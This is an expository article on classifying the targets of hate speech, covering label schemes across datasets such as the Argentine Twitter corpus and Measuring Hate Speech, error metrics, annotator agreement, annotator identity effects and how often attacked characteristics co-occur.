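# Classifying the targets of hateful speech: attacked characteristics, their overlap, and unequal accuracy across groups

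## What it means for a post to target a group

Hate speech is language that attacks people because of a trait they share with others, such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Social media platforms, police forces and researchers use software to find it, and most of that software only labels posts as hateful or not. Knowing whom a post attacks is often just as useful. One post can attack people for several traits at once, and a detector that catches most attacks on one group may miss many attacks on another.

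*Hate speech detection* means predicting whether a post is hateful, whoever its target is. *Target detection* means predicting which characteristics or groups a post is aimed at. In one of the main datasets, a post can have a target without being hateful.

### Hate speech and ordinary insult

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, gender "or other identity factor". The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022) has similar wording and adds that the characteristic may be "real or attributed". If someone abuses a Sikh man because they think he is Muslim, that is still anti-Muslim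 hate speech.

Both definitions depend on the reason for the attack. Calling a stranger an idiot is an insult, but adding "like everyone from that country" brings in a group and makes the sentence a candidate for hate speech. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) explicitly required this link to a group in their corpus of Twitter replies to Argentine news outlets. An insult or aggression could count as hate speech only if it appealed, explicitly or implicitly, to at least one protected characteristic. They did not require a call to violence, which they labeled separately.

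Toxic and offensive language are broader categories that include much abuse unrelated to anyone's group. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, distinguish hate speech from them by the same test, membership of an identity group. Tone is a poor guide to whether a post is hateful. Swearing at a referee is offensive but usually not hateful, while a polite proposal to take the vote away from a religious minority is hateful under most definitions. For this reason, Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, chose a definition that explicitly includes subtle and humorous forms.

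The main disagreement is over which characteristics count. Bäumler and colleagues report a rough consensus that hate speech attacks people for group membership or identity, but no consensus on whether only certain protected groups qualify. Pérez and colleagues include political affiliation, physical appearance and being in conflict with the law. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, a dataset of abuse on Reddit, put attacks on parties and occupations under "affiliation-directed" abuse, because people join these more or less voluntarily, and keep "identity-directed" abuse for categories such as race, disability and class. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook and Instagram, protects a closed list of characteristics that includes caste and serious disease but not social class or body weight. It covers only attacks on people, so mocking a doctrine is generally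 allowed, while mocking its believers may not be. The same post can therefore be labelled hateful in one dataset and only rude in another, even if no annotator made a mistake.

### Characteristics, groups and mentions

An *attacked characteristic* is the trait for which a post attacks people, such as gender. A *target group* is the set of people who share that trait and are attacked for it, such as women. Datasets label the characteristic, the group, or sometimes both. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, annotators first ticked a characteristic such as gender and then a group such as women, men or transgender women.

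Group labels are easy to convert into characteristic labels. Sachdeva and colleagues recoded both "women" and "trans people" as gender to test their models on HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences. The group can't be recovered from the gender label alone, and a model that scores well on gender may still do badly on trans people. Some schemes mix the two levels. The Argentine corpus has a label for class, which is a characteristic, and one for women, which is a group, so it has no gender label for a post attacking men for being men.

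A post can mention a group without attacking it. "The mosque on Elm Street reopens on Friday" mentions Muslims, more or less, and attacks nobody, but a list of group names would flag it. Posts can also attack a group they don't name. In the Argentine corpus, one reply to a headline about protesters who had blocked an avenue to demand a minimum wage told them, with an expletive, to get to work. The reply appears among the hateful examples for class, but it contains no word for poor people, so a list of group names would miss it. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, has a separate mark for tweets that imply their target without naming it.

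### Two meanings of "target"

Annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus judged whether a comment was "directed at or about" any individuals or groups based on a list of characteristics. A comment could have a target without being hostile, and annotators named targets across the corpus's whole range, from supportive to genocidal speech. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that only 48 comments in the corpus have no target group.

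In the other, narrower meaning, the target is the group that a hateful post attacks. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for "hate-based rhetoric" and for the groups it targeted. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, a group was labelled as a post's target only if the post expressed hate toward it. *ParsHate* also uses the narrower meaning.

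The difference caused a problem when Sachdeva and colleagues trained a model on the first corpus and tested it on the second. Their model had learned to identify a target in any comment about a group, but many Gab posts that referred to a group had no target label because annotators had not found them hateful. Each such post would have counted as a false alarm, so the researchers dropped every Gab post without a target label, which left 7,801. Their test therefore measured how well the model identifies the target of a post when annotators have already determined that it has one.

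Four awkward cases show where the two meanings part, and where neither is much help.

| Post | Target as "directed at or about" | Target as the group under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the women who run a food bank | Women | None |
| A post quoting an insult against Muslims in order to condemn it | Muslims | None |
| A reply mocking a woman politician's weight | Women, if annotators think her gender matters | Women, if annotators also find it hateful |
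| "Send Karim back where he came from" | National origin or citizenship status | Nationality, if annotators find it hateful |

Supportive posts show the difference between the broad and narrow meanings most clearly. A researcher who wants everything people say to or about women needs the broad meaning, which includes posts supporting them, but a moderator looking for attacks on women would waste time on those posts.

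Quoted abuse is harder for software to classify than for people, because the abusive words are in the post. Vidgen and colleagues gave such posts a separate category, counter speech, which covers content that challenges or condemns someone else's abuse. Meta allows people to repeat slurs or hateful speech to condemn or report on them if the intention is clear, and may remove the post if it isn't. So applying the narrow label requires judging the writer's purpose, which is mostly unnecessary for the broad label.

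Pérez and colleagues give a real example of the weight insult, a reply to a news item about a woman politician that mocks her as fat and hopes a criminal will visit her. They list it under women, though their scheme also has a label for appearance. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Gab Hate Corpus have no appearance label, so their annotators must decide whether an insult about a woman's body attacks her as a woman. If not, the abuse has no group target, and in the scheme of Vidgen and colleagues it would be person-directed. The United Nations excludes all communication about public officials from hate speech, which makes more sense for complaints about a voting record than for a reply like this one.

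The post about Karim can qualify even though it names one person, because every definition above covers individuals as well as groups. It is hard to classify because its wording doesn't show whether it attacks him for his nationality or only for being a migrant. Meta protects migrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to insects, and puts calls for exclusion in its second, milder tier. The post therefore breaks Meta's rule if it attacks Karim for his nationality, but apparently not if it attacks him only for being a migrant.

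### One label or several

The invented post "Poor [ethnic group] families on that estate just don't want to work" attacks people for both their class and their race.

*Binary* classification labels each post as hateful or not hateful, and the correct label for the invented post is hateful. *Multi-class* classification assigns each post exactly one category from a list, such as race, class, gender and none. *Multi-label* classification makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, so a post may receive no label, one label or several. With the labels in the order race, class, gender, the invented post is labeled (1, 1, 0).

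If the scheme is multi-class and the annotator picks race, the post is not counted as an attack on poor people. It also enters the training data as an example of a post that does not attack class, although the complaint about not wanting to work is very typical of class hatred. A classifier that predicts "class" is marked wrong. Bäumler and colleagues object more generally that multi-class schemes treat labels as mutually exclusive, when one text can attack several group affiliations of the same person.

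Allowing only one label per tweet would discard a fifth of the labels in the Argentine corpus, or 2,180 of the 10,895 labels that cover eight characteristics on 8,715 hateful tweets. This figure may overstate the loss, since a single annotator's vote was enough to add a characteristic to a tweet that the majority had found hateful. Multi-label schemes also lose information, because a post gets the same labels, race and class, whether it attacks poor members of one ethnic group or two separate groups in turn.

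Under the narrow meaning of "target", multi-label output also shows whether a post is hateful. Annotators of the Argentine corpus marked one or more characteristics only after deciding that a tweet was hateful, so every tweet with a marked characteristic is hateful. Under the broad meaning, a target label doesn't show whether a post is hateful. The food-bank post has a target label too, and it still has to be checked with a hate speech detector.

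### Who uses target labels

Moderators need to know a post's target because their rules depend on it, as Karim's case shows, and because they may have to justify a removal to the person who wrote the post. According to Bäumler and colleagues, police and reporting centres want to know which groups are targeted most by hate speech, so that they can follow trends and adapt their response. Reporting centres are non-profit organisations that help victims get content deleted and start criminal proceedings. The Council of Europe also asks its member states for figures on criminal hate speech broken down by ground, including combinations of grounds.

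Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) summarises a monitoring exercise in which 41 organisations from 24 EU countries sent platforms 3,356 notices of suspected illegal hate speech. The European Commission describes the organisations as non-profit or public bodies with expertise in illegal hate speech. Anti-Muslim hatred was the most common ground, at 16.6%, ahead of sexual orientation at 15.4% and xenophobia at 14.5%. These are shares of what the organisations reported, so a group with an active organisation behind it will probably feature more in the notices than one without.

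Researchers can use a looser definition than the police can. Sachdeva and colleagues mention studies of how social media posts affect the health of the communities they target, and the design of interventions against hateful content. Supportive posts would make police statistics meaningless, but a health study might well want them in its data, which is an argument for the broad meaning.

### Counting errors

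Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 attack people for their class. The numbers are invented.

| | Attacks class | Does not attack class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier applies the label "class" | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Classifier does not apply it | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of posts that truly carry the label, 100/1,000 = 10%. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's labels that are right, 60/80 = 75%. *Recall* is the share of true cases it finds, 60/100 = 60%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of true cases it misses, or one minus recall, 40/100 = 40%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-cases it wrongly labels, 20/900 = 2.2%.

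Plain accuracy here is 94%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that never applied the label would score 90%. Researchers therefore prefer *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 falls when the label is rarer, even if the classifier's error rates don't change. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, the classifier finds 6 of the 10 true cases in 1,000 posts and wrongly labels 22 of the other 990. Precision drops to 6/28, about 21%, and F1 to 0.32. So a lower F1 for a rarely attacked group does not by itself show that the classifier misses more of the attacks on that group, which has to be checked by comparing false-negative rates.

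*Macro F1* is the plain average of F1 over the labels. If the classifier scores 0.67 on class and 0.80 on race, its macro F1 is about 0.73, no matter how few posts attack class. Papers use the word "macro" loosely, though. Sachdeva and colleagues weight each label by how often it occurs, so common targets affect the average most. If 30% of posts attacked race and 10% attacked class, the same two scores would average 0.77 under their method.

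A false negative in hate speech detection leaves an attack online and harms the people it targets, while a false positive harms the writer of the post, who may lose it or have to appeal. Sometimes that writer belongs to the group the detector should protect. Vidgen and colleagues keep a category for non-hateful slurs partly because targeted communities reclaim such words, and a classifier that relies on the word alone will flag those speakers' posts. A detector can be fair to the people attacked, missing the same share of attacks on every group, and still wrongly flag one group's members far more often than another's. Target labels make it possible to compare missed attacks across groups, but comparing false positives across writers' groups requires knowing who wrote the posts, which target labels don't record.

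## Which characteristics datasets label, and how annotators choose them

Annotators can record an attack on poor people only if the label set includes a category for it. The dataset's designers choose the categories before annotation begins. Any target they omit will be missing from the counts, and a classifier trained on the data can't learn to identify it.

### What the label sets contain

Bäumler and colleagues found 28 datasets, published between 2016 and 2023, suitable for training multi-label models on English text. Most teams had written their labels from scratch, so a label set is typically used in only one dataset. Only eleven of the 28 are meant to cover hate speech in general. Nine cover one kind, such as misogyny or Islamophobia. Others are mainly about toxic or offensive language and include attacks on identity as one type. The largest dataset, with more than 1.8 million comments,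 is in this last group. It has 24 identity labels covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, but none for class, nationality, age or politics.

The table compares some of the best-known label sets with two newer ones. ETHOS is a small collection of YouTube and Reddit comments. HateXplain is larger, and its annotators also marked the words that led to their decisions. *HateDay* (2024) samples tweets from a single day in several languages and countries, and *ModelCitizens* (2025) collects ratings of posts about eight groups.

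| Dataset | Posts | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Argentine corpus | 56,869 Twitter replies to news outlets | Women, LGBTI people, racism, class, politics, appearance, criminals, disability |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter | Race or ethnicity, religion, national origin or citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability, political identity, with sub-groups |
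| Gab Hate Corpus | 27,665 posts from Gab | Race or ethnicity, nationality or region, gender, religion, sexual orientation, ideology, political identification, mental or physical health |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | Ten classes, which name groups such as Arabs |
| ETHOS | 433 comments with detailed labels | Gender, race, national origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion |
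| *HateDay* | Tweets from one day | Free text |
| *ModelCitizens* | 6,822 posts | Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, women |

Of the lists given in full here, only the Argentine one has labels for class, appearance and criminals. It has none for religion, so annotators had to label an antisemitic reply as racism, which covers race, skin colour, language and national identity, or leave the attacked characteristic unlabelled. Age has no separate label either. Pérez and colleagues put old people under appearance, together with fat people.

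Free text avoids some of these problems. When annotators for *HateDay* call a tweet hateful, they write down the group it targets, so the data can include groups nobody anticipated. Someone then has to sort the answers and decide whether "the unemployed" and "slum dwellers" belong together. Measuring Hate Speech compromises for race and gender, with a fixed list of sub-groups plus an "other" box.

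The choice of groups can also depend partly on whether researchers can recruit enough of their members. *ModelCitizens* started from the 13 vulnerable groups in an older dataset, ToxiGen. It kept the eight that were most likely to face online hate from a North American perspective and that had enough members on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants.

### Contested characteristics

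Pérez and colleagues based their list partly on how human rights treaties define discrimination. The treaties name race, colour, sex, language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, property, birth and "other status". Political opinion is named directly, and class fits under social origin and property. Appearance and trouble with the law fit only under "other status".

However, those treaty provisions limit how states may treat people, and rules on speech usually cover fewer characteristics. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia covers incitement against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Neither provision mentions gender, sexual orientation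 or class. The Council of Europe's recommendation has a longer, open-ended list that includes age, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. Meta's list, described in the first section, is closed and omits class and body weight.

None of the 28 datasets in the survey by Bäumler and colleagues follows a legal framework, so the number of posts labeled hateful in one of them is a poor estimate of how many posts are illegal under any country's law.

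**Class.** People are abused for being poor, and some of the abuse is threatening. In the Argentine corpus, about 16% of the replies that attack people for their class also call for some action against them, compared with about 1% of the replies that attack women. The main argument against a class label is that class hatred is hard to separate from ordinary political opinion. Someone who complains about welfare spending or roadblocks may despise the poor or may only dislike the policy, and annotators often can't tell which. This is a reason to improve the guidelines rather than drop the label, because without it the abuse would stay in the data unlabelled.

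**Appearance.** The definition that Bäumler and colleagues adopt lists physical appearance first among the characteristics. Appearance is also the second most common label in the Argentine corpus, applied to about a fifth of the hateful replies, so a team that includes it will report a good deal more hate speech than one that doesn't. But an insult about one person's weight often isn't aimed at a group, and only 34 of the 1,803 replies labelled for appearance call for action. Hate speech is probably hardest to distinguish from rudeness when it concerns appearance.

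**Political opinion.** In a reply that annotators found hateful, an Argentine reader hoped a new coronavirus variant would reach the country soon and compared Peronism, the country's best-known political movement, to cancer. Treaties protect political opinion, which supports the label. But politics consists largely of attacking opponents, and parties hold power in a way that religious minorities mostly don't. Vidgen and colleagues' separate category for attacks on affiliations seems a sensible compromise, because users of the data can include it or leave it out. The Gab Hate Corpus separates ideology from political identification, but Sachdeva and colleagues had to merge the two labels before they could compare the corpus with Measuring Hate Speech.

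The legal case for labelling attacks on criminals is weak, since it is fair to condemn people for their crimes and no list above names criminals. The practical case is stronger. Of the 1,642 replies attacking criminals, 722 (44%) call for action, the highest share for any characteristic. One praised neighbours who had beaten a suspected car thief to death. A platform could remove such replies under a rule against incitement to violence without treating criminals as a protected group, but a researcher studying whom people threaten in Argentina would miss many cases without the label.

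Accusing people of crime can also disguise another motive. In reply to a story about a police operation in an area controlled by Mapuches, an indigenous people, one reader insisted that the people there were criminals, not Mapuches, and wanted them shot. The corpus lists the reply under racism, though annotators who accepted the writer's description of the target would have listed it under criminals.

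Datasets differ in whether they label dominant groups as targets. Measuring Hate Speech has sub-group labels for white people, men, Christians and straight people, while the Argentine corpus has no label for any of them. Bäumler and colleagues argue against limiting the groups in advance, because such limits depend on the culture and new targets emerge over time. Christians, for example, are a majority in some countries and a persecuted minority in others.

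Including dominant groups in a dataset does little harm as long as sub-groups have separate labels, because anyone can leave the dominant groups out later. If a dataset keeps only "race" or "gender", users can't separate attacks on men from attacks on women, for example. The objection to including dominant groups is that counting attacks on white and Black people side by side makes them look equivalent. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, compare the two but warn against treating them as equivalent, since hate speech has historically targeted mostly non-white groups. Their data has 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting white people.

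### How small targets disappear

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) pooled 13 datasets for *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* and kept only the English tweets, 83,230 in total. The original labels together gave 44 categories of hate speech, some with hardly any posts, such as "economic" with four tweets.

They then grouped all categories about ethnicity or immigration as racism, and attacks on men and on women as sexism. They also ignored any class with less than 1% of the hateful tweets, to keep the data reasonably balanced. Six classes remained, plus "not hate".

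| Class | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Racism | 8,216 |
| Sexism | 7,938 |
| Other | 2,186 |
| Disability | 1,438 |
| Sexual orientation | 1,170 |
| Religion | 709 |

Four tweets are too few to train or test a classifier, so merging was reasonable. The small number more likely reflects what the 13 teams looked for than how rarely people attack the poor. Many teams had collected tweets with keywords, several specifically for sexism or racism, and none of the 13 datasets was about class. Because the six resulting classes include no label for attacks on poor people, a reader who sees only those classes might conclude that such attacks hardly occur.

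The big classes are also narrower than their names imply. Almost half of the racism tweets, 3,727 of 8,216, come from one dataset about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic. Another dataset supplies 1,387 of the 1,438 disability tweets, so a model that does well on "disability" here has mostly learned how one team collected and labelled its tweets.

### How the Argentine corpus was made

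Pérez and colleagues collected replies to the Twitter accounts of five Argentine news outlets (La Nación, Clarín, Infobae, Perfil and Crónica) for a year from March 2020. They kept only direct replies, so that the news item would be the whole context, and only articles containing a pandemic-related word, such as "quarantine" or "fever".

A random sample of these replies would have contained very little hate speech. The researchers therefore listed slurs and other loaded expressions and kept an article if at least two of its replies contained one. They then randomly sampled up to 50 replies from each article, whether or not they matched the list. This left 56,869 replies to 1,238 articles. This method biases the sample less than choosing individual posts by keyword, because it can still include hateful replies that use none of the listed expressions.

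The list still affects what the corpus contains. The list includes the phrase "go to work" and a word for people who live in shanty towns, both typical of class hatred, as well as neutral words such as "Peruvian" and "feminists". It has no expression for disabled people, and disability was the rarest label. That may be a coincidence, since the list also has no party-political insults, yet politics was the fourth most common of the eight labels.

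Six native speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken around Buenos Aires, annotated the data. The researchers wanted people with a background in the social sciences or humanities who used social networks a lot and had no experience in artificial intelligence. They hired four women, one man and one non-binary person, all highly educated and aged 25 to 40. Four of the six identified as members of groups targeted by hate speech (women and LGBTI people), and two were activists in organisations for vulnerable groups.

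Each annotator first took a paid test on ten articles, which everyone passed, and then labelled 15 training articles and received feedback. After that, the work went as follows:

1. Two annotators read every selected reply to an article, along with the outlet's tweet and the full article.
2. For each reply, they decided whether it was hateful. If they thought it wasn't, they moved on.
3. If they found it hateful, they marked whether it called for action and ticked one or more of the eight characteristics.
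4. A third annotator read only the replies that at least one of the first two had found hateful.

A reply counted as hateful if two annotators marked it as hateful. This saved a lot of reading, but a hateful reply that the first two annotators both missed was never reviewed again. In total, 8,715 replies, about 15%, counted as hateful. Because of how the team chose the articles, that percentage can't be used to estimate how common hate speech is in replies to Argentine news.

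### Where annotators agree

Racism was the most common characteristic and disability the least common. The table is sorted by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of annotator agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Characteristic | Alpha | Hateful replies | Share that call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.735 | 1,803 | 2% |
| Criminals | 0.618 | 1,642 | 44% |
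| Racism | 0.608 | 2,469 | 27% |
| Disability | 0.596 | 580 | 1% |
| LGBTI | 0.555 | 818 | 1% |
| Women | 0.531 | 1,332 | 1% |
| Politics | 0.509 | 1,428 | 10% |
| Class | 0.404 | 823 | 16% |

For the first question, whether a reply is hateful at all, alpha was 0.579. For calls to action it was 0.641.

Alpha compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement they would show by chance:

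alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators each apply a label to 10% of replies. If they did so at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. If they actually disagree on 6%, alpha is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67. Now suppose they each apply the label to only 1% of replies, so that chance disagreement is about 2%. Each disagreement lowers alpha more when a label is rare, so if they disagree on 1% of replies, alpha is only about 0.5, even though they agree on the other 99%.

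Something about class itself, rather than its rarity, must make it hard to label, though. The LGBTI label is on almost exactly as many replies and has a higher alpha, 0.555, and the disability label is rarer still and reaches 0.596.

Pérez and colleagues don't say what separates class hatred from other insults, but their examples suggest an answer. A reply telling protesters who demanded a minimum wage to get to work counts as class hatred. A reply calling teachers bums, with an expletive, counts as not hateful; it appeared under an article about a teachers' union that refused to go back to the classroom. Both replies accuse people of laziness, so the words alone don't explain the different labels. An annotator has to decide whether the writer despises these people for being poor or is angry about what they did, and whether teachers on strike are a class in the relevant sense.

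Class is also easy to confuse with other characteristics. In the corpus, it often appears together with racism and politics, so two annotators can agree that a reply about shanty towns is hateful but choose different characteristics. Appearance requires much less judgment, because someone who mocks a person for being fat usually mentions their weight explicitly.

### Crowds and trained annotators

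Sachdeva and colleagues report higher alphas for Measuring Hate Speech, between 0.60 and 0.75 for the eight characteristics, while five of the eight Argentine figures are below 0.60. The higher alphas do not necessarily mean that its annotators were better.

The Argentine team used six trained annotators. Measuring Hate Speech used 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They answered ten questions about each comment, covering respect, insult, violence, genocide and other matters, mostly on five-point scales. A statistical model combines the answers to place each comment on a single scale from supportive to genocidal. The workers also named each comment's targets, whether or not they thought it was hateful. After quality checks, 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments remained. On average, each annotator labelled about 17 comments and each comment had three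 or four annotators, although a few reference comments had more than fifty.

The question about targets in Measuring Hate Speech was easier than the Argentine one. Two annotators need only understand a comment to agree that it is about Muslims. In the Argentine scheme, they must also agree that it is hateful, so every disagreement about hatefulness becomes a disagreement about the characteristics. One quality check also removed annotators who were bad at identifying targets, which may have raised agreement further. None of this applies to class, which Measuring Hate Speech does not label.

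Agreement scores from other datasets are even harder to compare. According to Bäumler and colleagues, only 13 of their 28 datasets come with both an agreement score and the method used to calculate it, and the methods differ. Reported agreement in ETHOS ranges from 0.84 to 0.98 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. HateXplain's creators used lists of hateful words to find posts, then had Mechanical Turk workers label them. Agreement on whether a post was hateful, offensive or normal had an alpha of 0.46.

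Although annotators for the Gab Hate Corpus had special training, their Fleiss' kappa for calls for violence is just 0.28. The same answers score 0.97 on a variant that adjusts for rare labels. The scores differ because calls for violence were so rare that annotators nearly always agreed there was none, but they often disagreed about the few posts where someone saw one. The 0.28 is probably more useful to a researcher studying calls for violence.

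Another approach is to train annotators until they agree. *HateDay* hired three people for each language or country, gave them detailed guidelines, and had them label practice batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. This produces consistent labels, but annotators learn to apply the researchers' idea of hate speech instead of their own. That is fine for testing a written policy but less useful for finding out what the targets of abuse think of it.

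### Annotators from the attacked group

Few datasets can show whether members of an attacked group label differently from other annotators, because most don't record who their annotators were. Measuring Hate Speech does, and Sachdeva and colleagues used it to study this question for race.

A raw comparison would be misleading, since some annotators are strict about everything and some comments are simply worse than others. The researchers separated these influences with a model from item response theory, a method that educational testing uses to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of the questions. It predicts the odds that an annotator chooses one rating over the next lower one:

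log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of choosing rating k, and θ is how hateful the comment is. The question's difficulty, δ, is higher for "genocide" than for "insult". The annotator's severity is α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), and a higher value means the annotator is less likely to see hate. τ_k allows for some steps on the scale being rarer than others.

The researchers fitted the model once to comments targeting Black people and once to comments targeting white people, which gave each annotator two values of α. The difference between these values shows which kind of comment the annotator reacts to more strongly. For Black annotators, the median difference was 0.35, with the stronger reaction to comments targeting Black people. The model uses log-odds, so their odds of choosing the higher rating were e^0.35 ≈ 1.42 times as great for a comment targeting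 Black people as for an equally hateful one targeting white people. For white annotators, this odds ratio was 0.97, a very slight lean the other way.

These are medians, and both groups varied widely. Most annotators showed no significant lean when tested individually. Liberals were also more sensitive than conservatives to comments targeting Black people, while income and education made no significant difference. In a wider comparison, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were more sensitive to comments about their own group. Latino annotators showed no significant effect, although there were many of them.

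A single yes-or-no label for hate speech can hide these differences. One comment claimed that men are funnier than women because only men need humour to find sexual partners. Female annotators rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than male annotators did, but both groups mostly agreed that it wasn't hate speech.

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, returned to the same corpus with a simpler method and looked at many more groups. They used only the question that asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, to which annotators could answer yes, no or maybe. For each group, they compared its members' answers with everyone else's answers about the same posts. Their measure of intensity is

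I = (higher − lower) / (higher + lower)

where "higher" counts the cases in which the group's members saw more hate than the others, and "lower" the cases in which they saw less. If the two sides disagree 100 times and the group's members give the higher rating in 60 of them, I is 0.2.

When annotators judged attacks on their own group, 16 of 29 groups differed significantly from other annotators, with ten seeing more hate and six seeing less. Most of the differences were mild, with I between −0.25 and 0.25, though a few were large, notably among transgender annotators. So the tendency that Sachdeva and colleagues found for race extends to other characteristics, but it is weak and has many exceptions. The researchers also used a lenient significance level of 0.1, although they corrected for the number of comparisons.

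Whether an annotator belongs to the attacked group may not be the most important thing about them. Of the 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, 900 showed a significant difference. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than older people, perhaps because they are more used to how people write online.

Giorgi and colleagues also tried to imitate the annotators by telling language models to answer as a person with given characteristics, such as age, race and religion. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations then showed a significant difference. Where both the models and the humans showed one, the models' differences were practically unrelated to the humans' in direction and strength (a correlation of −0.1). The models were small, with at most about 11 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better. Still, it would be risky to replace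 a varied group of annotators with one model told to answer as different people.

All these results concern how hateful a comment seems. Sachdeva and colleagues leave for later work whether members of a group are also more likely to name that group as the target. The two effects are hard to separate in schemes that ask about hate first, since an annotator who doesn't find a post hateful never gets to name its target. Four of the six Argentine annotators were women. If the team assigned them at random, women were in the majority on about four in five of the replies that three people read. Agreement on attacks against women was nevertheless low, at 0.531, so belonging to the attacked group evidently doesn't ensure that annotators agree on whether it was attacked.

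Measuring Hate Speech recorded its annotators' incomes but has no class label, so nobody can use it to check whether poorer annotators notice attacks on poor people that richer ones overlook. The Argentine annotators were few and all highly educated, so nobody can check this with their labels either.

Researchers draw different conclusions about which annotators to hire. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, favour raters who identify with the people a comment is about, because their ratings are more nuanced than those of randomly chosen raters. *ModelCitizens* has both members and non-members of each targeted group, 828 people in all, rate how toxic a post would be to that group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that comparing members with non-members treats each community as if it had one opinion. It predicts particularly low agreement within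 communities on posts that contain slurs, which some members have reclaimed and others still find offensive.

Sending every post to members of the group it attacks would also burden them with reading hate speech. Sachdeva and colleagues advise against it for that reason, and would rather have annotators from the majority learn to notice what minority annotators notice.

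## How often targets occur together in the same post

Most hateful posts attack people for a single characteristic. In the Argentine corpus of replies to news outlets, 1,938 of the 8,715 hateful replies (22%) attack people for two or more.

| Characteristics attacked | Hateful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6,777 | 77.8% |
| Two | 1,718 | 19.7% |
| Three or more | 220 | 2.5% |

Pérez and colleagues write in their appendix that nearly 20% of the hateful replies attack exactly two characteristics. In the main text, they give this figure for two or more characteristics, but only the appendix version fits their other totals.

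*Label cardinality* is the average number of labels per post. The hateful replies have 10,895 labels for the eight characteristics, so their cardinality is 10,895/8,715 = 1.25. Over all 56,869 replies, most of which have no label, it is only 0.19. A cardinality is meaningless unless the reader knows which posts it covers. It also doesn't show how the labels are spread. It would be 1.25 if a quarter of the posts had two labels and the rest had one, or if one post in 28 had all eight and the rest had one. The Argentine replies are close to the first case. The 220 replies with three or more labels have only 682 labels in total, so nearly all of them have exactly three.

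Replies that attack several targets most often combine women with appearance. Class comes next, paired first with racism and then with politics, and the fourth most common pair is racism with politics. Even a short post can attack several targets. One reply to an item about a celebrity's love life compares a woman to a pig and uses "Bolivian" as an insult. The researchers list it among their examples for women, though it also mocks her body and her supposed nationality.

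Pérez and colleagues also counted which characteristics readers attacked under the same article, even in different replies. Counted this way, the overlaps were spread over more pairs, including appearance with politics. Overlap within an article differs from overlap within a reply, because one reader may insult a politician's party while another insults her looks. Article-level counts are useful for predicting which news stories will attract several kinds of abuse, but not for deciding how many labels a single reply needs.

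### Association or mere frequency

Two labels may often occur together simply because both are common. The usual check is to calculate how many posts would have both labels if each label were spread over the posts independently of the other:

expected posts with both = (posts with A × posts with B) / all posts

In the Argentine corpus, 1,332 replies attack women and 1,803 attack appearance. If the two labels were independent among the 8,715 hateful replies, about 276 replies would have both by chance (1,332 × 1,803 / 8,715). The expected number falls to about 42 if the calculation uses all 56,869 replies.

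The paper shows the pair counts in a heat map and gives only their ranking in the text, but its totals imply a minimum for the most common pair, women and appearance. A reply with two labels contains one pair and a reply with three labels contains three, which makes about 2,450 pairs in all. Eight characteristics can form 28 pairs, so the average pair occurs about 87 times, and the most common one must occur at least that often. Women and appearance therefore occur together at least twice as often as the 42 times expected among all replies. The totals are not enough to tell whether they also occur together more than 276 times.

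The choice between the two benchmarks matters even more for the 28 pairs of labels combined. The data contain 2,450 co-occurrences, compared with about 5,800 expected by chance among the hateful replies and about 890 among all replies. The labels therefore seem to occur together less often than chance by the first benchmark and more often by the second.

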